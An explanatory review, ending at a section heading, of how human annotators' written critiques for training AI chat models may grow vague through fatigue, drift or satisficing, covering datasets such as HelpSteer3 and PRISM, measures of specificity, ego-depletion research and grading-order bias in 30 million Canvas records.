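# Fatigue, drift and vagueness in human-written feedback over long annotation projects

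## Who writes feedback for AI models, and over what periods

Companies that build AI chat models pay people to judge what those models write. These annotators read a user's request and one or more responses to it, then record which response is better or how good each one is. On many projects, they also write a free-text critique explaining what is good or bad about a response and why. Developers use the judgments and critiques to train other models. Some annotators do this for an afternoon and others for months, and their writing can change during that time.

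A critique is specific to the extent that it identifies a particular fault or merit, where it lies and what would change it. Vagueness is the lack of specificity, so a vague critique would fit many other pieces of work equally well. Tone is how positive, negative or polite a critique is, apart from its claims about the work. An annotator's standard is the quality they require before giving a certain judgment, and a stricter standard is also called greater severity.

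Feedback can vary for several reasons. Fatigue is a temporary loss of attention or effort that comes from continued work, and rest can reverse it. Drift is a lasting change in the standard or wording an annotator applies to work of the same quality. Satisficing means doing just enough for the client to accept the work, and even a rested annotator may do it on the first morning. Public data from AI projects is rarely enough to distinguish the three, so much of the evidence comes from crowdsourcing, grading, peer review, code review and doctors' notes.

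### From a judgment to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An annotator sees responses A and B to the same request and picks one. Records of such picks are preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, which reads a request and a response and outputs a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to picks:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

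Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A about an 88% chance of being picked. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the picks people made. The reward model then scores the chat model's new responses in place of the annotators, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Reward models can also be trained on ratings instead of comparisons. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained a reward model to predict the five ratings. Drift affects ratings and comparisons differently. If an annotator grows stricter and takes a point off everything, the reward model learns from ratings that are a point lower. In a comparison, the same strictness lowers the annotator's opinion of both responses equally,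 so they still pick the same winner. The winner can change, however, if the annotator becomes stricter about some responses than others, for example because they have come to dislike long answers.

Unlike a pick or a rating, a critique can show a model where the mistake is. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained one model to imitate human critiques and another to revise a response by following them. In use, a separate model drafts an answer, the critique model criticises it and the revision model rewrites it. The critique model copies the annotators' prose, including their writing habits.

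### What HelpSteer3 asked of its annotators

NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through two vendors. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and programming tasks, and Translated supplied them for tasks in 13 languages other than English. Three to five annotators judged each task. They wrote 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, about each response, always in English. In the first sentence, they had to grade the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The rules let annotators look up facts online but not use language models.

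Under the full guidelines, printed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators must avoid "vague statements/lack of specificity" in their critiques, as well as first-person statements, lists and spelling mistakes. For each task, an annotator rates two responses on five scales each and ticks boxes for up to a dozen kinds of fault. The annotator also writes a critique of each response without mentioning the other, chooses the better response, and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. The writing totals 110 to 550 words per task.

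The average critique was 438 characters long, or a little over 70 words at six characters a word, which is near the bottom of the permitted range. In the multilingual part, the average was 339 characters, or under 60 words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simpler requests that left annotators with less to check. That is plausible, but annotators who wrote just enough to meet the 50-word minimum would also produce short critiques, and average length alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

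Feedback can follow the rules on form and still be vague. Two annotators critiqued the same response, an explanation of "tourism marriage". One objected that the promise of "unique experiences" did not deserve its own bullet point, which is specific enough for an editor to act on. The other graded the response perfectly helpful and praised it as "clear and understandable", which could describe many other responses. Both critiques open with the prescribed phrase and exceed the minimum length by fewer than ten words.

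For each response, NVIDIA then kept the three critiques whose helpfulness grades agreed most, and dropped cases where even those three grades were far apart. This filter makes the training data cleaner, but it also hides drift because it removes critiques from annotators whose standards have moved away from everyone else's.

### How much people still write

Models now do much of the grading. As early as 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 annotated two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in place of humans. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 favours its own responses and gets only 86% right on RewardBench, a test of how well a system picks the better response. They add that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate, although these companies had the strongest models.

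Large-scale collection continued into late 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The second wave of collection ran until 7 October 2025, and the vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour.

There is evidence that collections of human feedback were in use in 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a November study of models' tendency to agree with their users, analyses human choices from Community Alignment and two older collections. The page for *HelpSteer3-Preference* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists 16 models that cite it, including one with a name ending in "2603", probably for March 2026. These sources don't show how many new critiques companies are buying, and the totals that companies have disclosed are older and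 not detailed. Wang and colleagues noted in the HelpSteer2 paper that Meta reported over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model and, for Llama 3, 10 million training samples with no further detail.

### A day, a half-year and a project

A session is one sitting, an annotator's tenure is their whole period on the task, and the project lifetime is the whole run of data collection. For example, a hypothetical annotator working under HelpSteer3's rules might complete one session on a Tuesday during a tenure that lasts from September to February, on a project that starts before she arrives and ends after she leaves. These dates are consistent with HelpSteer3's timeline, as annotation began in August 2024 and NVIDIA released the data in March 2025.

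Suppose an annotator called Marta names three faults per critique at nine in the morning and only one by five in the afternoon, then is back to three the next morning. Her daily average is two in both September and February, so a chart of her daily averages is flat even though the number of faults she names falls during every session. Now suppose instead that she gradually learns which stock phrases the reviewers let through, and uses them all day. The number then stays steady within each session, but her daily average falls from two to one over the half-year. More breaks would help only in the first case.

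A change on one time scale can also look like a change on another. If Marta writes her critiques at the start of the working day until January and at the end of it afterwards, they become less detailed on the monthly chart, even though the cause is end-of-day tiredness rather than a lasting change in her.

Hiring can lower a project's average even if no individual annotator's feedback changes. If 100 annotators name two faults each on average, and the vendor later hires another 100 who name one, the project average falls to 1.5. The average can also hold steady while everyone who stays gets worse, if the vendor dismisses its vaguest writers every month.

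In HelpSteer2, inter-annotator agreement on helpfulness rose from a κ (kappa) of 0.465 to 0.706. Kappa measures how often annotators give the same judgment, corrected for chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the two measurements, NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and used up to five annotators per sample but kept only the three who agreed most. Some of the rise may well reflect people learning a clearer rule, but removing disagreement also raises κ by itself, and κ alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from that.

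### The records that would show a change

To sort these cases out, a researcher needs four facts about every critique:

- **Annotator identity** separates a change in the same people from the arrival of different people.
- **A timestamp** places the critique in the project and shows where one sitting ended and another began.
- **Order** gives the critique's position among the tasks that the annotator did that day.
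- **Guideline version** separates a change in the annotator from a change in the instructions.

It also helps to record the vendor, because a difference between vendors would look like drift in a project that switched halfway. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better" outright, while the judgments of Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, though easier requests in the multilingual data could also explain the difference.

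Even with complete records, drift in annotators' judgments is hard to detect because the work they judge also changes. Average coherence ratings rose from 3.30 out of 4 in the first HelpSteer dataset to 3.64 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger models, and they are probably right, but more lenient annotators would have produced the same rise. Projects can check for this with an anchor item, a fixed piece of work that annotators judge again at intervals. Because the item stays the same, any trend in its ratings comes from the annotators or their instructions.

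### What the public datasets allow

| Dataset | Written critiques | Work per person |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | On every response | About 35 critiques (mean) |
| OpenAssistant | Not among its collection steps | About 48 tasks (mean) |
| PRISM | One per conversation | 6 conversations (median) |
| Community Alignment | On 44% of comparisons | 26 conversations (median), 249 at most |

The HelpSteer3 mean is a rough figure, calculated by dividing the number of critiques NVIDIA kept by 7,000 people. It is little guide to the busiest annotators, who are the ones that matter here. Wang and colleagues do not mention annotator identifiers, timestamps or task order in the released data. Without those, researchers can use the dataset to study the critiques themselves but not to track how any annotator's critiques changed.

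*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that more than 13,000 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. They wrote prompts and replies, labelled them and ranked them, but did not write critiques. The dataset could therefore reveal drift in ratings, if its files record who did each task and when, but not whether critiques grew vaguer.

PRISM comes closer. The codebook in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists a pseudonymous identifier for each of the 1,500 participants, who left 8,011 pieces of open feedback. A third party's copy on Hugging Face, *prism alignment*, also gives the date, time and duration of each conversation, so a researcher could put each person's comments in order. It has no column for guideline version, but that matters less because collection lasted only one month, from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Six conversations are too few to show how a person's feedback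 changes over a long project, though PRISM could show whether people's comments get shorter over their first few attempts.

Community Alignment is the best candidate of the four. It separates judgments by annotator, and some people did ten times the work of a typical PRISM participant or far more. Collection ran in two waves, from 10 April to 5 May and from 19 September to 7 October 2025, so anyone who took part in both would have written critiques almost half a year apart. However, these dates apply only to the waves, and a study of sessions would need a time or position for each critique.

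Any comparison of early and late critiques would also have to account for how the project ran. Annotators first judged ready-made requests and then wrote their own, so the early and late critiques concern different material. They had to explain every choice during training, but only 28% of their choices afterwards. Auditors removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted text in or seemed to be using AI. In all, the project dropped more than 350 annotators for failing several checks of various kinds, so those who remained may look steadier than the full workforce was.

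Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older dataset, has the heaviest known load per person. The comparison table in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The dataset contains no written critiques, and its judgments cannot be traced to individual annotators.

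## What makes a critique vague, and how to measure it

Counting the faults an annotator names, as in the example of Marta, is a crude way to track specificity. "The middle section has problems" and "The third paragraph gives ethanol's boiling point as 87 °C, but it is 78 °C" each name one fault, but only the second would help anyone correct the response.

A fully specific critique has four parts: the fault, its location, a reason and the change needed. In the ethanol critique, the fault is a wrong temperature, the location is the third paragraph, and the correct figure is both the reason and the change. Praise can have the same parts, with a merit in place of the fault and no change needed.

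Medical educators have used a similar definition. In a mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), a trainer watches a trainee doctor see a patient and then fills in a form. In *Quality of written narrative feedback and reflection*, Pelgrim, Kramer and colleagues (2012) rated the comments on a modified version of this form in Dutch general practice. In effect, they counted a comment as specific if it made clear at least two of three things: which part of the consultation it concerned, what went well or badly, and why. They rated "physical examination" as moderately specific and "pleasant contact" as not specific. Their standard for a specific comment was fairly low, since one of their examples, "the consultation could have been finished more quickly", doesn't identify what took too long and would fit any slow consultation.

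Proposed changes also vary in how much they help. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, rates this on a five-point scale. A comment that states an action but leaves the author unsure how to carry it out ranks below one that only implies an action but gives the details. *RbtAct* (2026) uses a similar scale and gives "improve experiments" as an example of the lowest grade. "Add more detail" would be no more helpful as advice to a chat model.

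The definition of vagueness also suggests a direct test, which is to show a reader ten responses to the same request and a critique of one of them, and ask which response the critique describes. If the critique is so vague that the reader can only guess, they will be right about one time in ten. The responses must answer the same request because otherwise the reader could identify the right one by its topic. For example, a reader could easily match "A clear explanation of photosynthesis" to the only response about photosynthesis, even though the praise would suit any competent explanation.

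### Hard cases

A critique can be very short and still be exact. "Paragraph two misdates Waterloo" has four words, but it names the fault and the place, and anyone can look up the right date. By contrast, this one has 51 words:

> The response is mostly helpful. It addresses the user's request and provides useful information in a clear and well-organised way. Some parts could be more detailed, and a few points could be explained better. Overall, the response is easy to follow and gives the user a good understanding of the topic.

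It would meet HelpSteer3's minimum length and open with the prescribed phrase, yet it would fit thousands of responses. It appears to criticise something, but "some parts" and "a few points" could refer to any part of a response.

A critique can be hedged without being vague, as in "The second date may be wrong, since the treaty came after the war." An ambiguous critique has a few definite readings, and one question to the annotator would settle which was meant. For example, "the bank example is wrong" is ambiguous if the response has two examples about banks. A specific critique can also be false. "Step three should divide by two" names a place and a change even if step three is correct. Any measure of specificity alone will give full marks to an invented fault, so someone has to check accuracy separately.

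The most awkward case is an honest "nothing wrong here". If a user asks for the capital of France and the response is "Paris", an annotator can add little to "correct". That critique is vague by definition, since it would fit every other correct answer, but it isn't a bad critique. For longer responses, the annotator can do better by naming what they checked, as in "all five dates match the museum's website".

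Critiques that report no faults are hard to score. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) calculates the share of a reviewer's negative points that come with evidence, and sets the share to 1 if there are no negative points. A reviewer who has stopped looking for faults would therefore get a perfect score. A score of 0 would instead penalize annotators for judging good responses. It is better to count "nothing wrong" critiques separately and compare them with what other annotators found in the same responses. A project can also include responses with known faults and check which annotators miss them.

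### Counting words and phrases

Word count is the easiest measure to use, and it carries some information. Chan, Sebok-Syer and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Electronic Data to Capture Qualitative Comments*, analysed 1,825 comments about trainees in a Canadian emergency medicine programme. They scored each comment out of 5 for evidence of what the trainee did, a suggestion for improvement, and a link between the two. Longer comments tended to score higher on all three, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.46.

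Length still exaggerated the differences in quality between groups of comments. Comments on electronic forms averaged 16 words, against 12 on paper, and their average quality score was 0.51, against 0.41. They were 0.29 standard deviations longer but only 0.12 standard deviations better. More experienced doctors wrote shorter comments, but years in practice correlated less strongly with quality (−0.08) than with length (−0.2). Word count is probably even less informative on AI projects with a minimum length, because annotators can reach the minimum with filler.

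Other counts come closer to measuring specificity. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) counted the requests in reviews of computer science papers, and the references to particular sections, figures, pages or lines. The average review had four or five requests and two or three references. These counts are easy to inflate, since even "Section 3 is good" contains a reference. Chat responses rarely have numbered sections, so for critiques of them, counting quotations from the response would be a reasonable substitute for counting references.

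Repetition is another sign of stock phrasing. A common measure is distinct-n, which *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) defines for word sequences of any length n:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

The stock comments "The response is clear and helpful" and "The response is clear and accurate" each have five pairs of neighbouring words, or ten in all. Four pairs appear in both comments, so there are only six different pairs, and distinct-2 (different pairs divided by total pairs) is 6/10 = 0.6. The comments "The boiling point given is wrong" and "Step four leaves out the salt" also have ten pairs, all different, so their distinct-2 is 1.

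Two further sets of comments show how the measure can mislead:

| Comments | Different pairs | All pairs | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boiling point given is wrong"; "Step four leaves out the salt" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| "The response is clear and helpful"; "The response is clear and accurate" | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| "Everything here reads quite nicely overall"; "A solid answer with good flow" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
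| "The date in line two is wrong"; "The date in line nine is wrong" | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |

Distinct-n measures variety of wording, so two empty compliments get the top score if their wording differs, and two exact corrections score poorly if they repeat the same words to describe the same kind of fault. Researchers have found that distinct-n falls among crowd workers as they gain experience. Such a fall is a reason to read the comments, but it doesn't prove that they are vague.

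The score also depends on the amount of text, because every extra word adds to the total but only new words add to the number of different words. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) drew texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution of words, and the score for single words fell sharply as the texts got longer. This is a serious problem for studies of fatigue, because if tired annotators write less, distinct-n can rise while their critiques get worse.

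Liu and colleagues' correction divides the number of different words N by the number one would expect in a random text of C words, if all V words in the vocabulary were equally likely:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Crowd workers rated the diversity of responses from ten dialogue generation methods. The correction raised the score's rank correlation with these ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. It also changes the score very little for small samples. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the denominator for 1,000 words is about 984, so the corrected score is less than 2% higher than the original. The correction is large for 100,000 words, where the denominator is about 29,400, but one annotator's session is much closer to 1,000 words.

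For sessions, it is simpler to draw the same number of words from each batch before comparing them. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) notes that most diversity measures favour shorter texts. Its related solution is to rank each text only against others of the same length.

### Predictability

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the model finds most of a critique's words likely, the critique is predictable, and stock phrases are usually predictable. The standard measure is the average surprise per word:

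$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

A later section describes a model that uses the wording of doctors' notes to detect fatigue. Predictability is a flawed measure of vagueness, though, because spelling mistakes, unusual names and odd grammar make a text less predictable without making it more specific. An annotator writing in a second language could look more specific than a fluent colleague who makes the same points.

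Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used a model's probabilities in a way that comes much closer to the definition of vagueness. They tested how far one reviewer's critique x helps a language model predict another reviewer's critique y of the same work:

$$\text{information} = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

Suppose the language model gives critique y a probability of 1 in 1,000 by itself and 1 in 100 when given critique x of the same work. Critique x makes y ten times as likely, so it must say something about this particular work. A critique that said only "clear and helpful" would leave the probability almost unchanged. Before the calculation, Xu and colleagues had another model rewrite both critiques in a standard style so that shared phrasing would not count. In one version, they also gave the language model the abstract of the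 reviewed paper first, so that a review got no credit for repeating it.

Xu and colleagues compared this method with asking GPT-4o to grade reviews. On about 180 student reviews, GPT-4o's grades matched an instructor's somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.48 for the version of the method that used abstracts. But GPT-4o's scores were easier to inflate. In a test on reviews of 300 research papers, they rose slightly when the researchers added meaningless sentences. When the researchers replaced the human review with one that another model had written from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.7 standard deviations, while the information score fell by 0.6.

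This method would suit projects like HelpSteer3, where several people judge each response. It would undervalue an annotator who is the only one to spot a fault. It would also fail if everyone used the same chatbot to write critiques, since the critiques would predict one another even if nobody had read the response.

### Rubrics, graders and tone

Human graders can assess meaning directly, usually with a rubric. Mooney, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *A Long-term Faculty Development Initiative Improves Specificity and Usefulness of Narrative Evaluations*, used the Narrative Evaluation Quality Instrument (NEQI), which separately scores the range of skills an evaluation covers, how specific it is and how useful it would be to the student. In 123 evaluations of neurology students written before the training programme, the averages were 2.6 for range, 1.8 for specificity and 2.0 for usefulness.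 The average total was 6.4, below the developers' suggested minimum of 7. Graders were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.79 out of 1. An evaluation can earn points for range by mentioning many skills briefly, so the specificity score is more relevant to vagueness than the total.

An instrument for scoring student feedback has the same problem to a greater degree. *An innovative assessment tool for evaluating narrative feedback quality* (Jacobs, van Son and colleagues, 2023) scored comments that groups of medical and biomedical students wrote about their courses. The rubric gives up to 20 points, with 11 needed to pass. Half of the points are for "usability" (an opinion, an argument and a suggestion) and "context" (clarity and examples). The rest are for structure, whether the course can act on the comment, whether it answers the question, respectful language and spelling.

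The comment "Give better and more in-depth lectures!!!" got only 4 points. A hypothetical comment, "We liked the lectures because they were well organised", could get 12 points and pass, even though it would fit any well-organised course. It could get 4 points for an opinion and an argument, 2 for being clear without examples, and 2 each for answering the question, using "we" and correct spelling.

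Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, avoid some of this by checking for content before style. In their rubric for explanations, graders first look for a decision and a reason, and stop if either is missing, so a well-written critique with no reason gets no credit for its writing. If both are present, graders judge wording and relevance, and then look for evidence.

Graders can drift too. If they grade September's critiques in one month and February's in another, a change in their own standard will look like a change in the annotators. Researchers should shuffle the critiques and hide the dates, much as Jacobs and colleagues removed students' year of study before grading. A model grader is cheaper but agrees only moderately with people. The model that Kuznetsov and colleagues used to judge how actionable and well grounded a review was had a kappa of just over 0.5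 with human scores.

Tone needs to be measured separately from specificity. A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative, and a politeness classifier looks for features such as thanks, requests and softened criticism. "Thank you for this thoughtful answer" is positive and polite but vague, while "paragraph two misdates Waterloo" is blunt but specific. A sentiment classifier can also respond to the critique's subject matter instead of its tone, so "correctly lists the deaths and injuries" may be labelled negative.

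Some rubrics combine tone with content. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers unrelated to the PRISM dataset, gives each comment 0 to 2 points for actionability, specificity, justification, solution and tone, then divides the sum by ten. A courteous comment with no content scores 0.2, and a precise but hostile one loses 0.2. If annotators became ruder over six months, their average would fall even if their comments stayed as specific. A study of drift should therefore report the five scores separately.

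### Specificity in real feedback

Pelgrim and colleagues collected 485 mini-CEX forms, and trainers wrote comments on about nine in ten. By the study's own definition, 74% of the comments on what could be better were specific and 9% were not specific at all. Of the comments on what went well, 67% were specific. If praise also tends to be less specific on AI projects, better chat models will make critiques vaguer on average because they will earn more praise, even if annotators don't change how they write.

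Trainers and trainees wrote a plan for how the trainee would improve on only 12% of the forms, although the form had a space for it. *Quality of Narratives in Assessment* reports a similar gap in three other settings, where between 4% and 13% of comments on students gave recommendations for improvement. Critiques need separate scores for how specifically they describe the fault and how specifically they describe the change, because people can be good at one and hardly attempt the other.

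Pairs of trainers and trainees also differed widely. On average, 67.5% of a pair's forms had a specific trainer comment on what could be better, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so pairs one standard deviation below and above the average would be at about 46% and 89%. If a project replaced some of its annotators, differences this large would easily hide a modest decline in specificity. These trainers had training in giving feedback and worked with one trainee for a year, so paid annotators who never meet the reader may well be less specific.

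In the student study, Jacobs and colleagues graded 635 comments, which averaged 12.1 points out of 20. The average scores on each item, as a share of the maximum, were:

| Item | Share of maximum |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | 91% |
| Usability | 73% |
| Context | 68% |
| Language | 56% |
| Applicability | 53% |
| Structure | 42% |
| Spelling and grammar | 38% |

The students nearly always answered the question, but were worse at supporting their answers with examples. Third-year students averaged 13.1 points and first-years 11.5. The two groups were made up of different students, so the gap can't show how any one student's feedback changed. Better spelling could also account for part of it.

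Many comments are never graded because they are blank or only a few words long. In the emergency medicine study, 33% of the 1,018 paper records had three words or fewer, and 22% had none. On the electronic forms, which came later, the figures were 24% and 16% of 1,538 records. Chan and colleagues excluded all of these records from the quality analysis, so the true average quality was probably lower. In their discussion section they write that doctors skipped comments more often on the electronic forms, which contradicts these counts, but the counts are consistent with the number of records they excluded. A specific comment such as "Paragraph two misdates Waterloo" is only one word over the cutoff. On AI projects with a minimum comment length, the same lack of effort would more likely appear as padding, which is harder to count.

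*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) analysed annotators' written reasons for preferring one AI response to another. The 24,698 justifications averaged about four sentences. About 47% of the sentences stating the preference contained "because", and Wang and colleagues conclude that the rest gave no explanation. But the count leaves out the other sentences in each justification, and "because" is a poor guide even in the sentence stating the preference. "Response 1 is better because it is more helpful" contains the word but explains nothing. An example in the annotators' guidelines gives a reason without using the word, saying that the user asked for lower-case item markers and the worse response used capitals.

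The guidelines may also have encouraged some vagueness. Another example justifies a slight preference with "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", without specifying what was better about them, so annotators who copied it would have written vague critiques while following the guidelines.

Wang and colleagues then measured what the justifications were about in two ways. They searched for keywords linked to each of HelpSteer2's five rating scales, and they asked a language model whether each justification discussed that quality. The results were very different:

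| Quality | Found by keywords | Found by model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the keyword search, which used only words among the 500 most common and had just six for helpfulness. That must be part of the reason, since "it did what the user asked" is about helpfulness and contains none of the six. But the model was also given a very broad question, whether the text discussed "the helpfulness or understanding of the response(s)", and almost any reason for preferring a response could count. Human labels for a few hundred justifications would show which figure is more accurate.

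Neither figure measures specificity, because "Response 2 is more helpful" would count as a mention of helpfulness under both methods. The gap between them still matters for studies of change over time, because a project that switched from keywords to a model halfway through would record a sevenfold rise in mentions of helpfulness even if its annotators wrote as before.

Single critiques are also too noisy to reveal much about their writers. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of four annotators had written an explanation of how two sentences were related. It was right 57.3% of the time from one explanation, against 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50. Each explanation mostly reflects the item it is about, so it takes many to show an annotator's habits clearly. To find out whether Marta has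 become vaguer, a researcher would do better to compare 50 of her critiques from September with 50 from February than to compare one from each month.

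## Fatigue within a working session

An annotator's critiques can get vaguer over a working day for reasons other than fatigue. The annotator may be satisficing, having learned early in the day how little the client will accept. They may be bored, which a change of task can fix without rest. Practice can also shorten critiques, because people who know a task well need fewer words to make the same point. Contrast effects can also make an average response look worse straight after an excellent one and better after a poor one.

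These causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Length | Tone | Speed | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls | Possibly curter | Slower if the annotator keeps trying, faster if they cut corners | Recovers |
| Satisficing | Settles near the minimum | Bland | Fast | No change |
| Boredom | Falls | Flat or irritable | Faster | Recovers, as it would with a new task |
| Practice | Falls, but specificity doesn't | No change | Faster | Most of the gain remains |
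| Contrast | No trend | Depends on the previous item | No trend | The previous item matters less |

Annotators may write shorter feedback more quickly because they are tired or because they are practiced, so a study also needs to measure how specific the feedback is or look at what happens after a break. Few studies do either. As *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* notes, researchers usually assume that a task has caused mental fatigue if performance on it drops, for example between the first and second half of a 30-minute test.

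### Two accounts of mental fatigue

According to one account, people have a limited store of self-control that demanding work temporarily runs down, an effect psychologists call ego depletion. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment, in which one group does a task that needs self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do the same second task. If this account is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

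Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, write that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the groups. When another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the difference fell to nearly zero. With one method of correction it changed sign, according to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review. A joint project by 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, also failed to find the effect.

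Defenders of the account blame the task used in the replication. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that participants in the original version got into the habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to break it. The 23 laboratories kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-forming stage. Englert and Bertrams, responding to a later multi-site test, argue that it was inconclusive. An effect that appears only with the right version of the task would be a poor basis for planning annotators' shifts. However, these experiments test whether effort on one task harms performance on a different one straight afterwards, so their failure doesn't show that people can write critiques for eight hours without getting worse.

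In the other main account, from Kurzban and colleagues, people feel effort because they are giving up other things they could do with the same attention, not because a resource runs out. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their description of the feeling as a "measurement of the costs" of carrying on. These are opportunity costs, the value of what people give up. Daydreaming is always available and instantly rewarding, so it always competes with the task. According to *Feeling the force*, if the reward for a long task is fixed, the balance of cost and reward gets worse as time passes, and people withdraw effort.

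On the resource account, a bonus can't restore what has been used up, while on the opportunity-cost account it can make a task worth the effort again. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, participants reported more mental fatigue the longer they worked, and less once the researchers added a reward near the end. This favours the opportunity-cost account, though someone running low on a resource might also push harder for money. Both accounts may be partly right. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* found declines in attention that fitted several explanations, including these two.

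### 30 million grading records

The largest study of feedback over a run of work is *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, by Pei, Wang and Li at the University of Michigan. They used data from Canvas, a website where students hand in work and teachers grade it. They started with 30 million submissions that people graded between 2014 and 2022, then removed attendance marks, assignments with fewer than three different grades, very small and very large assignments, and assignments that took under five seconds per submission to grade. About 10 million records remained, and 30% of them had a written comment.

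For the main analysis, they used queues of 5 to 60 submissions and fitted this model:

$$y_{iga} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Order}_{iga} + \gamma X_{iga} + FE_g + \epsilon_{iga}$$

Here y is the outcome, such as the score, for student i on assignment a with grader g. Order is the submission's position in that grader's queue, counted in groups of ten. X covers the student's past grades and background, and class size. FE is a fixed effect, which gives each grader their own baseline. Without it, harsh graders who happened to have long queues would make it look as if graders grew harsher as they worked through their queues. Pei and colleagues also measured each score relative to the assignment's average, so that hard assignments wouldn't distort the result.

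Two language models rated the comments, one for sentiment and one for politeness. Compared with the first ten submissions in the queue, later ones did worse on all three outcomes (in standard deviations):

| Position | Score | Sentiment | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.046 | −0.042 | −0.024 |
| 21–30 | −0.083 | −0.069 | −0.030 |
| 31–40 | −0.109 | −0.093 | −0.050 |
| 41–50 | −0.153 | −0.103 | −0.048 |
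| 51–60 | −0.212 | −0.144 | −0.079 |

If scores on an assignment had a standard deviation of 10 points, a submission in the last group would lose about two points. The change in politeness is much smaller. More than a quarter of the fall in sentiment had happened by the second group of ten. Exhaustion seems unlikely to explain such an early decline unless the assignments were long.

Submissions also aren't graded in random order. Graders may skip a confusing submission and return to it at the end, and submissions that arrive late tend to be graded late. When Pei and colleagues excluded the last 10% of submissions to arrive, the drop in scores at positions 51–60 shrank from 0.21 to 0.18.

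Surnames provide a better test. Canvas lists submissions alphabetically by default, and many graders work down the list, so a student called Young comes late however good her work is. Pei and colleagues compared these graders with others whose order had little to do with the alphabet. Under alphabetical grading, students with surnames from A to E scored 0.016 standard deviations higher than they otherwise would, and students from U to Z scored 0.017 lower. The text of the paper gives figures about ten times as large, but its chart and regression table both show the small ones. UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024), the university's own account, also supports the small figures, reporting a gap of 0.6 points out of 100. Press reports usually give this gap, which is much smaller than the effect of position.

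We would expect some of the difference, because few students with surnames late in the alphabet are as far back as 55th in the queue. But in a class of 30, the table above implies a gap of about 0.08 between the first ten students and the last ten, and the surname gap is only 0.033. Graders didn't follow the alphabet perfectly, which would shrink the surname gap somewhat. The rest of the shortfall suggests that the effect of position is partly due to weaker work ending up late in the queue.

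About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, according to UMSI News. Among them the surname gap reversed, with students at the start of the alphabet getting lower grades. This is good evidence that grading order matters, because a gap caused by prejudice against certain surnames or a real difference in ability would not reverse with the order.

Comments followed the same pattern. Under alphabetical grading, U–Z students received comments that were 0.03 standard deviations more negative and 0.02 less polite. These differences are small, but the quality of the work seems unlikely to explain them.

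### Were the late graders simply better at finding faults?

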